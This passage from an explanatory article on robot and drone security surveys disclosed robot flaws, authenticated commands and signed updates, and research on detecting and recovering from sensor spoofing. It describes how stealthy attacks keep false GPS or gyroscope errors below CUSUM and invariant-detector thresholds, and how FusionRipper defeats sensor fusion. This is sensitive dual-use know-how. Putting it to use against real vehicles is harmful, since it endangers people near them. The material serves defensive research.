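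The second flaw let a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing. The third let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and prevent them from taking back control. This is more dangerous than an ordinary loss of connection because the operator can't stop the robot while someone else is steering it. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix. An attacker must first get onto the robot's network, and there is no report that anyone has done so to a Vision 60 in service.

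An attacker may not need to be near a robot that takes commands through the internet. A researcher known as tokay0 found that a digital certificate taken from one Shark robot vacuum could command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud service. He bought two vacuums and used the first one's certificate to control the second. In 24 hours he also saw about 674,000 serial numbers that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature. Those vacuums may have been exposed, but the count doesn't show that any were hijacked. SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything.

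### Why disclosures are not a sample of attacks

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has links to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a public database on 2 December 2026. It lists published weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these findings from its first analysis:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
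| Robot flaws exploitable over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The first figure covers both attackers on the other side of the world and those who must be within Bluetooth range. It also covers much more than robots, since only 255 records are specific to them. In the third figure, the other half of the robot flaws may also have been fixed without the database having evidence of it, as could easily happen with the UniBLEed firmware. Still, the share of robot flaws with a confirmed fix is far below the 90 per cent for AI software. The last figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen, not a count of injuries or attacks.

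The database lists weaknesses that researchers have looked for and published, so these numbers don't measure how often anyone attacks a robot. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robotics security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A G1 costs about $20,000, and Laflamme spent roughly three months working on his. A manufacturer may have no entries because its robots are secure or because few researchers can afford them.

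A high severity score doesn't mean attackers are using a flaw. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in the software of Universal Robots' industrial arms that scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. When the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks that had used it.

The lack of known attacks, which Surve, Shabtai and Elovici also noted for humanoids, is only weak reassurance. Researchers publish their attacks and sometimes collect a reward for them, but criminals and armies have good reason to keep theirs secret. If a robot falls or wanders off, its owner will probably suspect a fault before an attack.

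The counts also depend on what people include. VicOne, a security company that helped build the database, said in 2026 that it had tracked more than 20 incidents and disclosures involving robots and similar AI systems in 18 months. That total mixes attacks with published weaknesses. VicOne also has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the risk, because it works in robot security.

### Authenticated commands

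A robot can reject false commands if it checks who sent them. Suppose the robot and its operator share a secret key k. For each command m, the operator's device adds a counter n, which increases every time, and computes a tag:

t = MAC(k, n, m)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose output, called a tag, nobody can predict without the secret key k. The robot computes the tag itself and accepts the command only if the result matches the tag sent with it and the counter n is higher than before. An attacker can't change the command without k, and can't replay an old one because its counter is too low.

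The cases above involved different failures of access control. The Vision 60's control page had no login. UniPwn relied on keys that anyone could look up, and in UniBLEed the cloud service gave a robot's key to people who didn't own the robot. The Shark vacuums' certificates were genuine but allowed commands to other people's machines. A secure design therefore has to give each robot its own key, release that key only to the owner and limit what each user can command.

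Even if authentication prevents an attacker from forging commands, the attacker may still be able to jam the radio link or discard the operator's messages, so the robot also needs a safe response when commands stop arriving.

### Separate networks for movement

The first UniBLEed attack went from a chatbot to the computer that controls the motors. In Unitree's software, one master program starts the Bluetooth, update and motion services, so a flaw in a convenience feature can expose the robot's movement to attack. A safer design would run the controller on a separate computer and network, with a gateway that passes on only a few types of command, such as a walking speed within fixed limits. An attacker who took over the chatbot might still make the robot walk, but couldn't replace its balance software.

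Owners can also isolate the whole robot. Universal Robots says its arms aren't designed to be directly accessible from the internet, but TechRadar notes that an infected computer on the same factory network could still reach one. Mayoral-Vilches advises Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. An isolated Wi-Fi network alone would not have stopped UniPwn, which began over Bluetooth.

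### Signed updates

An attacker who can alter a software update can get into a robot without attacking its command link. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that all Unitree models, as of 26 February 2026, could accept altered firmware as genuine.

If every robot contains the key used to encrypt updates, someone who extracts it from one robot can alter an update and encrypt it again. A digital signature uses two keys. The manufacturer signs the update with a private key that it never gives out, and the robot checks the signature with a public key, which can't create new signatures. Taking a robot apart therefore doesn't let an attacker sign a false update.

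The robot should recheck its software each time it starts, because an intruder with root access could change it after installation. Makris warned that malicious software on a Unitree robot could also block new firmware without the owner knowing. The robot must also refuse outdated versions, since an old release with a known flaw still has the manufacturer's valid signature.

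## How can a machine notice that its sensors are wrong?

Access control and signed updates keep intruders out of a machine's software, but they don't stop a false satellite signal or a loud tone from corrupting its sensor readings, and most readings carry no signature to check. The onboard computer can still check whether a reading is plausible by predicting it from the commands it has issued and a model of how the vehicle responds to them. The difference between the actual reading and the prediction is called the residual.

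The residual is almost never zero, because sensors are noisy, the wind blows and the model is only approximate. A detector therefore needs a rule for how large a residual has to be, or how long it has to last, before it counts as a sign of attack. This kind of detection works on the readings alone, so it applies to any sensor, unlike the receiver checks for satellite signals.

### Testing one reading at a time

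A Kalman filter already calculates how large the residual should normally be. If the prediction has variance P⁻ and the sensor σ², the residual r has variance P⁻ + σ². The chi-squared test compares the two:

χ² = r² / (P⁻ + σ²)

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes this as one of the most widely used tests for bad readings, usually with a threshold of 3.841. The filter can discard a reading that scores above the threshold or apply only part of its correction.

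In the first worked example of the filter, P⁻ was 1 square metre and σ² was 4, so the test accepts any residual up to 4.4 metres. The false offset of 3 metres gives a χ² of 1.8 and passes.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, 5 per cent of honest readings exceed 3.841. Discarding them does little harm. But if each one raised an alarm, a drone with five position readings a second would have a false alarm every four seconds. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and lets in larger errors:

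| χ² threshold | Largest residual accepted | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.841 | 4.4 m | 4 seconds |
| 9 | 6.7 m | 74 seconds |
| 25 | 11.2 m | 4 days |

The test also responds to a change in the error rather than to the error itself. In the same example, the residual falls to about 0.3 metres after ten readings, so the readings look normal even though the estimate is off by 2.7 metres.

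### Adding up small errors

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect an error that is too small to stand out in any single reading. After each reading k, the detector updates a running total S:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

Here b allows for ordinary error. If b is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, S keeps falling back to zero. A residual that stays above b makes S grow, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold τ.

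Let b be 0.2 metres and τ be 2 metres. A residual that stays at 0.6 metres adds 0.4 metres to S at each reading, so it triggers the alarm after about five readings, or one second. A residual that stays at 0.3 metres triggers it after about four seconds. Halving τ to 1 metre would halve both delays, but then a gust that raised the residual to 0.5 metres for one second would cause a false alarm, because it would add 1.5 metres to S.

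### A drift that raises no alarm

An attacker who holds the residual at exactly 0.2 metres adds nothing to S, however long the attack lasts. With a filter gain of 0.1, each reading still shifts the estimate by 0.02 metres. At five readings a second, the estimate drifts by 0.1 metres per second, or 6 metres a minute, and the controller flies the drone the same distance in the opposite direction.

This simplified example has one dimension and a constant gain, and it assumes that the velocity used in the prediction is always right. A filter that also estimates velocity would respond differently to a steady drift. Real readings contain noise, which leaves less of the allowance for the attacker. The attack also works only if the attacker knows the filter's prediction at every moment and no camera or other sensor contradicts the false position.

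*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) derives the most damaging attack that a CUSUM detector will miss. The attacker first sends a reading with an error just large enough to raise S to the threshold, then keeps S there. In the example, the first reading could be 2.2 metres off, but every later one only 0.2 metres off. After a minute, the total shift would be 6.2 metres instead of 6.

The threshold τ therefore has little effect on a long, slow attack. The speed of the drift is

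v = fKb

where f is the number of readings per second and K is the gain. Lowering b would slow the drift, but if b falls below the ordinary residual, S climbs without any attack. A designer who wants a smaller b needs a model that predicts the vehicle's movement more accurately.

### Predicting movement from commands

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that always holds for a physical system, because its states follow physical laws. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built a detector from such properties, which they call control invariants. Their model describes how a particular vehicle, with its particular controller, should respond to a command:

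x′ = Ax + Bu  and  y = Cx + Du

Here u is the target, such as a roll angle, x is the model's internal state, x′ is the next state and y is the predicted result. Vehicles of the same type use equations of the same form, and the numbers in the matrices A, B, C and D come from test flight data. For a 3DR IRIS+ drone, the model stopped improving after about five flights.

The detector averages the squared error over a window of time, raises an alarm if the average is too high, and otherwise starts again from the vehicle's reported state. For the IRIS+ with one autopilot, the window was 2.6 seconds. Within a window, the prediction uses the commands but not the sensor readings, so, unlike in a Kalman filter, a false reading can't shift the prediction towards itself.

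Choi and colleagues tested eleven combinations of vehicle and control software, including four real vehicles and several simulated ones. They lacked equipment such as a suitable sound source, so they inserted code that falsified inertial and GPS readings, motor signals or control settings. The detector caught every attack in 20 missions per combination, taking 0.2 seconds on average. It raised no false alarms in 20 further missions per combination without attacks.

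The detector raised no false alarms in 220 missions, which is a good result but still compatible with a true rate of about one in 75 missions. The attacks were also large. In a test of how the error grew with attack strength, a "10 per cent" attack replaced the roll angle with a random value up to 36 degrees either way. An early alarm is also not enough to save the vehicle. In one real flight, the detector caught a gyroscope attack after 100 milliseconds, but the study included no response to the alarm and the drone crashed.

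The team assumed that the attacker lacked knowledge of at least one of the vehicle's physical properties, its control settings or its current commands. They conceded that an attacker who could imitate the vehicle closely enough might escape detection, but expected this to be hard through an indirect channel such as sound.

### Staying inside the allowance

Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, showed how much an attacker can do without triggering such a detector. They attacked vehicles protected by control invariants, a detector based on extended Kalman filter residuals, or both. Recordings of five to seven missions were usually enough for them to fit the same kind of model as the defender's and work out each detector's threshold and time window.

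Their code then added false values to the vehicle's angle readings while keeping its own copy of the detector's running total. When the total approached the threshold, the code stopped adding false values. At the end of the window the detector reset its total to zero, and the attack could begin again. The table shows how far off course the vehicles went without triggering an alarm, averaged over five missions.

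| Vehicle | Length of mission | Deviation with control invariants | Deviation with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m |
| Simulated rover | 50 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Real drone | 50 m | 11 m | 8 m |
| Real rover | 36 m | 11.2 m | 9 m |

On a simulated 5-kilometre mission, the drone went more than 100 metres off course. That could put a delivery in the wrong street, but it is about 2 per cent of the distance, compared with 16 per cent on the short missions. The deviation over 50 metres fell to 4 metres when the team simulated a drone with the much tighter threshold that Choi and colleagues had calculated for a Parrot Bebop 2.

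The attack could inject larger errors when a drone changed flight mode. When the real drone switched from cruising to landing, the model's prediction of its roll angle was up to 11 degrees wrong even without an attack, so a detector needs a loose threshold at that moment to avoid a false alarm. With the larger errors, one drone kept climbing after it was commanded to land, and a simulated one crashed. Dash and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for steady flight, take-off and landing, and windows of varying length, but left the design of these defences to later work.

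The attacker in these experiments had far more access than someone with a radio or loudspeaker. The team replaced software libraries on the vehicle, so the attack code could read the control data and alter the angles precisely. They acknowledge that doing this with sound would be harder in practice. The experiments are strong evidence that a vehicle can go well off course without raising an alarm, though they do little to show that an outsider could steer it there.

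### Measuring the damage before an alarm

Quinonez and colleagues designed their detector, SAVIOR, to shrink the allowance by using a more accurate model. Choi's team used linear equations, which only approximate a drone's motion because its sideways acceleration depends on the sines and cosines of its tilt. SAVIOR uses the full non-linear equations, with the vehicle's mass, thrust and similar values estimated from test flights. It makes its predictions with an extended Kalman filter and replaces the fixed time window with a separate CUSUM for each sensor.

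The team tested SAVIOR on an Intel Aero drone, on a small self-driving car and in a flight simulator. Their attacks, like Choi's, used software to replace the sensor data. SAVIOR detected false GPS positions after 0.2 seconds. When the camera feed falsely showed the car half a metre from its line, SAVIOR raised the alarm after 0.1 seconds.

On the drone, the detector from Quinonez and colleagues could catch nearly every attack with a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. When they set the threshold of their version of Choi's method low enough to detect nearly all the attacks, its false-alarm rate was about 40 per cent. This can be consistent with Choi's record of no false alarms, because a detector only needs such a low threshold if the attacks are small. The comparison may put Choi's method at a disadvantage, because Quinonez and colleagues gave it a 3-second window, while Choi's team had chosen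 windows from 0.5 to 4.7 seconds to suit each vehicle.

A more basic limitation of detection rates is that they don't measure how far an undetected attack can move the vehicle. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, so the detection rate for that attack is zero whether the vehicle is moved 10 centimetres or 10 metres off course. Quinonez and colleagues therefore use a measure from their earlier research. They calculate the greatest deviation an undetected attack can cause in a given time, here 35 seconds, and plot it against the average time between false alarms. They include false alarms because any detector can limit the deviation by raising alarms constantly.

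A designer can compare this with the vehicle's surroundings, since an undetected drift of 3 metres may be harmless over a field but not beside a building. It also shows differences between detectors that perform similarly in ordinary tests. In one test, the team falsified a drone's altitude reading for 20 seconds while staying below each detector's threshold. The drone crashed with the older method, but with SAVIOR it lost some height and returned to its altitude when the attack ended.

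Despite its more accurate model, SAVIOR still raised false alarms when a gust hit the drone in simulation, because its equations didn't include wind and the controller's efforts to counter the gust looked like an attack. Adding a wind sensor to the simulated drone prevented the false alarms. On a real drone, the sensor would add weight and give the attacker another sensor to falsify. SAVIOR also can't detect an attacker who falsifies every sensor and motor signal consistently, because it would have no genuine signal to compare them with.

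### Does combining sensors stop GPS spoofing?

Self-driving cars can check their position more reliably than most small drones can. Besides using GPS and an IMU, many match lidar scans to a detailed map, which gives them a second absolute position. Engineers generally believed that such sensor fusion could defeat GPS spoofing, since a false GPS position would be only one input among several.

Shen and colleagues tested this on the fusion software in Baidu's Apollo, a Chinese self-driving system that already ran taxis. The software received one GPS position, five lidar positions and 200 IMU readings a second, and rejected outliers with a chi-squared test. For each point in a four-minute recording of a real drive, the team searched for the most damaging sequence of ten false GPS positions.

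On an ordinary road, the car's estimated position has to be about 0.9 metres wrong for the car to leave the road, and 2.4 metres wrong for it to enter the opposite lane. In 76 per cent of the ten-second periods, even the best sequence of false positions caused an error of less than 0.9 metres. The first false position could move the estimate by at most 6 centimetres, and five lidar positions then corrected it before the next false position arrived. With artificial, noise-free data, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres.

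In 14 per cent of the periods, however, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. The filter's gain explains how this growth could start. Each GPS position moves the estimate further when the estimate is uncertain, and lidar matching corrects less of the error when the matching is uncertain. Of the four factors the team examined, these two uncertainties had the strongest statistical link to the growth.

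The outlier test then makes the problem worse. Suppose the prediction and the lidar position each have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The test rejects a lidar position once it differs from the prediction by more than

√(3.841 × (0.01 + 0.01)) = 0.28 metres

If false GPS signals have moved the position estimate by 30 centimetres, the filter discards the correct lidar position as an outlier. The false GPS signal is then the only source of absolute position left. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

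In their attack, FusionRipper, the attacker waits for such a moment while following the victim in another car, tracking its position and transmitting false GPS signals. The attacker first measures when the filter is vulnerable, then increases the false offset exponentially. If each ten-second period had an independent 14 per cent chance of being vulnerable, an attacker who waited two minutes would have an 84 per cent chance of encountering at least one vulnerable period.

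On six recorded drives, with up to two minutes for each attack, FusionRipper shifted the car's position estimate far enough to take it off the road in at least 97 per cent of attempts, and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3 per cent. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. These figures use the best attack settings for each drive, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance. When the team chose the settings with a separate procedure that took up to half a day, the success rates averaged 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the opposite lane.

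All these rates come from feeding altered sensor data into the software, not from transmitting false signals to a moving car. The team assumed the attacker had already captured the GPS receiver and could make the false signals look as precise as real ones. Errors in the false position and the car's own steering corrections changed the success rates by less than 4 per cent. Most of the experiments tested one company's filter as it stood in 2020.

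Fusion protected the car most of the time, but not against an attacker who could choose when to attack. Shen and colleagues note that this type of system relies on the position estimate alone to determine whether the car is leaving the road, and uses the cameras and lidar to detect obstacles. A natural extra check would be to compare the estimate with the car's position between the lane lines, as measured by a camera, as long as the software didn't reject the camera data as an outlier too.

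### Adding a secret signal to the commands

The detectors described so far are passive, but a vehicle can also actively test its sensors by adding a small random signal to its own motor commands and checking whether the sensors measure the resulting movement. Control engineers call this physical watermarking. It works best against an attacker who replaces the real readings with a recording or simulation, because the false readings won't contain the latest random movements.

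Let w(k) be the secret signal at step k, with standard deviation W. Let e(k) be the difference between the reading and the value expected without the secret signal. An honest sensor gives

e(k) = g·w(k) + n(k)

where g is the vehicle's known response and n is noise with standard deviation s. The detector multiplies e by w and averages over N readings:

C = (1/N) Σ w(k)·e(k)

With honest readings, C is close to gW². With readings that contain no trace of w, it is close to zero. Chance variations in C are about Ws/√N, so the echo exceeds them by a factor of

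gW√N / s

Suppose the signal adds random accelerations of 0.05 metres per second squared, the accelerometer noise is ten times as large, and g is 1. The detector needs 2,500 readings to make the echo five times as large as the chance variations, which takes ten seconds at 250 readings a second.

Doubling the signal cuts the time to 2.5 seconds, but the drone shakes twice as hard, which could spoil a film shot or a precise landing. Measured as average squared error, the added control error is four times as large. Checking GPS this way disturbs the flight even more, because the random movements have to be large enough to show up in position readings that are off by a metre or so.

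Watermarking is much less effective against a slow drift, because the echo of the secret signal remains when an attacker adds a false offset to an otherwise genuine reading, as sound can do to a gyroscope. An attacker with code on the vehicle, like the one Dash describes, could also read the secret signal.

Choi and colleagues raised the possibility of a related check that would disturb the vehicle only at intervals. The vehicle would switch to different control settings and make a few manoeuvres. An attacker who didn't know the new settings would probably produce readings that didn't match.

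### Learned detectors

A neural network can learn from recorded data what normal readings look like, without anyone writing down the vehicle's equations. Choi and colleagues objected that large sets of attack data are hard to obtain for physical vehicles, and that a network trained only on normal data may raise many false alarms. Quinonez and colleagues added that a network may learn behaviour that a real drone doesn't have, and that its alarms don't explain what went wrong. An alarm from SAVIOR at least identifies the sensor whose readings didn't match the prediction.

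Those objections date from 2018 and 2020. Learned detectors have since achieved high scores, including the detectors of false satellite signals in Zeng and colleagues' survey. But the attacker in a recorded dataset can't respond to the detector.

Detectors have done much worse in tests where the attacker adapts to them. PercepGuard uses a neural network to check whether the box around a tracked object changes as expected. In the 2025 umbrella experiments, its alarm rate fell from 60.7 to 2.8 per cent after Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to evade it. That attack targeted a camera tracker rather than a motion sensor, and the attacker had full access to the tracker. A learned detector for GPS or IMU readings might be harder to evade, especially if its owner kept the model secret. But an attacker could buy the same vehicle and try different false signals until one raised no alarm.

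## How can it keep moving when a sensor can no longer be trusted?

To keep moving, a machine has to replace the false reading with a better value, either from its other sensors or from information it had before the attack. An alarm alone doesn't keep a drone in the air, as the crash in Choi's gyroscope test showed.

### How many false sensors are too many

Suppose three sensors measure a robot's position along a line and read 10, 10 and 13 metres. If at most one sensor is wrong, the robot must be at 10, because if it were at 13, two sensors would be wrong. If two may be wrong, the robot could be at 10 or 13. An attacker who controls two sensors can make both read 13 when the robot is at 10, and the robot cannot tell from the readings alone that the third sensor is right.

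Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the general limit for linear systems without noise:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)  and  y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, A describes how it changes, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is what the attacker adds to the readings. e can be any size for sensors the attacker controls and is always zero for the rest. The software can always recover the state despite s false sensors if and only if the state would still be observable, meaning that the readings determine it, after removing any 2s sensors.

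The factor of two comes from the attacker's ability to imitate a different state. Suppose only 2s sensors give different readings in states A and B, and the machine is in state A. The attacker takes over half of those sensors and makes them read as they would in state B. The machine would receive the same readings if it were in state B and the attacker had made the other half read as they would in state A, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

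A machine with three position sensors can tolerate one false sensor, because removing any two still leaves one to give its position. Tolerating two false sensors takes five. No machine can be sure of tolerating false readings from half or more of its sensors.

The condition is harder to meet when the sensors measure different things. A speed sensor gives the same reading everywhere along a straight road, so it can't determine position by itself. A drone with one satellite receiver and a dozen accelerometers therefore can't correct for a false receiver, even if every other sensor is sound. With a second source of absolute position, the drone could detect a disagreement but not tell which source was wrong, so it needs a third.

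Even when the condition holds, finding the false sensors can take a lot of computation, because the software has to look for the smallest set that explains all the readings. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total disagreement instead. With one reading from each of the three position sensors, it chooses the x that minimises

|10 − x| + |10 − x| + |13 − x|

The answer is the median, 10. In some systems this shortcut tolerates fewer false sensors than the full search. Real sensors are also noisy, and *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the guarantees to that case.

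### Three receivers, one false signal

Fitting three satellite receivers doesn't meet the condition, because one false signal reaches them all. All three then give false readings (s = 3), and a majority vote accepts them.

Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, object to triple redundancy in general because all the copies of a sensor are exposed to the same physical environment. Averaging the copies is worse than voting when only one is false. If only one of three gyroscopes is wrong, by 30 degrees per second, the average is wrong by 10.

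Most small drones therefore fail the condition for position. Yet several teams report that their drones recovered from false GPS signals, and some from attacks on every type of sensor at once. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it allows the machine to start in any state. Fawzi and colleagues note that prior knowledge of the state could narrow the possibilities. If a drone was flying normally ten seconds ago, its state at that time provides this prior knowledge, and it can predict its present position from there.

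### Finding the false sensor

Before the drone can use this knowledge, it has to identify which sensor to stop using. Sensor fusion makes that difficult because one false reading affects several estimates. In the White Sands test, a false GPS velocity changed the height estimate.

Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, built a system called DeLorean that diagnoses the attack after a separate detector raises the alarm. It assigns each estimated quantity to a sensor, such as position to GPS and tilt to the gyroscope. For each quantity x, it calculates two recent changes:

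e₁ = |x(t) − x(t−1)|  and  e₂ = |x(t−2) − x(t−3)|

If both changes exceed a threshold δ, DeLorean treats the sensor as under attack. Requiring two large changes keeps it from reacting to a single jolt. The threshold is three standard deviations above the median change in attack-free missions. DeLorean implements the rule as a factor graph, which links each observed change to the probability that its sensor is under attack.

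In 100 simulated missions with up to four types of sensor under attack, DeLorean correctly identified the attacked sensors 95 per cent of the time. Three methods that compared readings with a model's predictions did so 56 to 62.5 per cent of the time. Each method was also tested on only 20 windy missions without an attack. DeLorean wrongly flagged a sensor in one of them, while the other methods did so in three or four.

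The rule seems poorly suited to slow attacks. On one of the real drones, δ for position along one horizontal axis was 3.4 metres. A false position that drifts by 0.1 metres per second never changes that much from one step to the next, so DeLorean could fail to identify GPS as the cause even after the detector raised the alarm. However, the team reports recoveries from small and slowly growing errors.

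### Going back to a clean state

By the time the alarm sounds, the false readings have shifted the drone's state estimate. Switching off the sensor doesn't undo that, so the drone needs an estimate from before the attack.

DeLorean records the vehicle's state in consecutive windows. When the alarm sounds, it discards the current window and starts from the end of the previous one. It then uses a model of the vehicle's motion, f, and the commands u that the vehicle issued to calculate forward to the present:

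x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

The window has to be longer than the time an attack can go unnoticed. Dash and colleagues found that their detector caught a persistent attack on all the sensors within 3.3 seconds, but a careful attack on GPS alone could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds. They chose windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.

Even so, an attack that begins near the end of a window can contaminate the saved data. In one simulation, a slowly growing error began at 10 seconds, and the detector caught it at 25. The first window ended between those times, so DeLorean saved several seconds of false data. The drone was only 3.28 metres off its path and still recovered. Going back two windows would avoid the problem, but the drone would have to calculate up to half a minute of movement from the model alone.

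### Replacing the reading or the controller

Choi's team had used a simpler method four years earlier, with the same kind of linear model as in their detector predicting what each sensor should read. These predictions, which they call software sensors, run alongside the real sensors. When a real reading differs too much from its prediction, the vehicle uses the prediction until the two agree again.

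Choi and colleagues tested their software sensor on a 3DR Solo drone by inserting a false roll rate of 0.8 radians per second, about 46 degrees per second. Without the software sensor, the controller rolled the drone the other way to compensate, and it turned over and crashed. With the software sensor, the drone stayed stable. They report recovery from every attack they tried on six vehicles, including attacks on several sensors. They assume the attacker can't read the vehicle's internal state and so can't keep each error just below the threshold.

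A vehicle can also switch to a different controller. Dash, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *PID-Piper* that GPS readings falsified by up to 0.2 metres made a drone's ordinary controller swing the roll angle between −10 and 20 degrees.

A pure feed-forward controller calculates its command from the target and a model of how the vehicle responds, without using the state estimate, so a false position estimate has no effect on it. But it also can't correct for a gust that the model leaves out, which is why vehicles normally use feedback.

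PID-Piper runs a feed-forward controller alongside the ordinary one. Its developers trained the feed-forward controller to imitate the ordinary controller's normal behaviour and chose its inputs to limit how far one false value would spread. If the two controllers' outputs differ too much, PID-Piper switches to the feed-forward controller until the attack ends.

All three methods need a model built from data on earlier operation. *Recovery-by-Learning* uses a neural network to predict the vehicle's state from stored data and the overlap between different kinds of sensors, so it doesn't need the vehicle's equations of motion.

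### What counts as a recovery

The teams judged recovery by different standards. Choi's team mainly wanted to prevent a crash. Dash and colleagues objected that software sensors leave the vehicle in a holding state until a person intervenes, so they counted a recovery only if the vehicle reached its destination without crashing. By that standard, PID-Piper succeeded in 83 per cent of missions and software sensors in 13 per cent. The DeLorean team required the vehicle to finish within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

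The DeLorean study tested each method on the same simulated flying and driving vehicles. The table shows the percentage of successful missions. "Ignore all" is an earlier method that stops using all sensors once the alarm sounds and steers by the vehicle's stored history.

| Types of sensor falsified | Software sensors | PID-Piper | Ignore all | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
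| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

Dash's group got results for software sensors that conflict with Choi's own. When three or more types of sensor were attacked, every vehicle using software sensors crashed. The results may differ partly because Dash's group reproduced the method themselves and chose the attacks. The same group developed PID-Piper, which they did not design to handle attacks on all the sensors or lasting, drastic attacks.

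Diagnosis helps most when some sensors are still correct. In one real flight, a drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres on take-off while its GPS and accelerometer were under attack. Its barometer still worked, but the method that ignores every sensor sent it up to 18 metres and later landed it 15 metres from the target. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path. When all five types of sensor are giving false readings, the two methods perform identically because diagnosis has no correct sensor to identify.

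On three real drones and a rover, DeLorean completed every mission with up to three types of sensor under attack, and 80 per cent of missions with all five under attack. None of the vehicles crashed. The average success rate across the real and simulated vehicles was 93 per cent. The team produced the attacks in software, and assumed that the vehicle started outside the attacker's reach and had no obstacles in its path.

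The 10-metre test also applies only at the end of the mission, so a drone could drift well off course during an attack, pick up genuine GPS signals again and still pass.

### How long a substitute lasts

A substituted estimate gets worse with time because nothing corrects it. As in the example of the jammed drones, a constant accelerometer error a causes a position error of ½at², so a drone that has lost GPS exceeds an error limit E after

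t = √(2E / a)

That takes 45 seconds with the 10-metre limit and an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, or 14 seconds with ten times the error.

An error in the drone's computed tilt has the same effect, because the software subtracts gravity in the wrong direction. One degree of tilt adds a false acceleration of 0.17 metres per second squared, which uses up the 10 metres in 11 seconds. If the gyroscope has a constant error ω, in radians per second, the tilt error itself keeps growing and the position error becomes

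e = gωt³ / 6

An error of just 0.01 degrees per second would put the drone about 62 metres off after a minute.

Substitutes for the gyroscope fail much sooner. If the model leaves out an angular acceleration of 5 degrees per second squared, perhaps from an off-centre load, the drone's tilt is wrong by 10 degrees after two seconds and 40 degrees after four. Choi and colleagues keep their software sensors accurate by periodically resetting them to the real readings, but a vehicle can't do this with a sensor that is under attack.

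### Continue or land

These limits determine whether it is sensible to continue. The DeLorean team assumed that an attacker could affect a vehicle across 200 metres. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers that in 20 seconds, during which the smaller accelerometer error would move its position estimate by only 2 metres. It can fly through and then check its position again, unless the attacker follows it.

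Landing stops the position error from growing, but the drone comes down wherever it happens to be. Dash and Pattabiraman point out that this may be a dangerous place, and the attacker may be waiting there. Landing is a reasonable default over an empty field, but not over a motorway. Where neither choice is safe, a more accurate fallback gives the drone time to reach a better landing place.

### Controllers that learn to fly under attack

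Software can also avoid switching controllers by using one that works with or without an attack. *ARMOR* trains such a controller in two stages. It comes from the University of British Columbia, where Dash also developed PID-Piper and DeLorean.

In the first stage, a simulator tells a network called the teacher which sensor is false, by how much and for how long. The teacher compresses this information and the drone's state into 20 numbers, and a policy learns to fly from them. A real drone wouldn't have the simulator's information, so in the second stage a student network learns to produce the same 20 numbers from the last 200 steps of sensor-based state estimates. It minimises

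L = |l − l̄|² + |a − ā|² + L_attack

Here l and l̄ are the student's and teacher's numbers, a and ā are the actions the policy computes from them, and L_attack penalises the student for misidentifying the attack. The drone then flies with the student and the unchanged policy.

In simulated attacks on five types of sensor, *ARMOR* completed 88 per cent of missions on average without a crash. A controller with ordinary adversarial training completed 83 per cent, also without crashing. The difference was much larger when the drone met a kind of attack that was missing from its training:

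| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Success with ARMOR | Success with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Gyroscope | 60% | 0% |
| GPS | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 50% | 0% |
| Gyroscope | GPS | 70% | 5% |
| Gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 55% | 5% |

With slowly growing GPS errors, ARMOR succeeded in 80.7 per cent of missions. These results all come from one simulated quadcopter and preset error patterns, without an attacker searching for the controller's weaknesses. Training also can't supply information that the readings lack. If a false drift produces the same sensor readings as a real one, the student receives the same history in both cases and must produce the same output.

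The same laboratory has adapted the method to other problems. Salehi and Pattabiraman used a teacher and student to repair altered motor commands. *Software solutions for mitigating physical attacks against robotic autonomous vehicles*, Dash's 2025 thesis, also describes SpecGuard, a learned controller that has to avoid collisions and restricted zones while it recovers. SpecGuard addresses a gap in DeLorean, which ignores obstacles.

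### Finding a position from the ground below

A drone can slow the drift, or stop it, by using the ground as a reference. Visual odometry, a relative of optical flow, adds up the movement between camera images. Its error grows roughly with distance instead of with the square of time. With a 1 per cent error, a drone flying at 10 metres per second is 10 metres off after a kilometre, which takes 100 seconds. In that time, an accelerometer error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put it 50 metres off.

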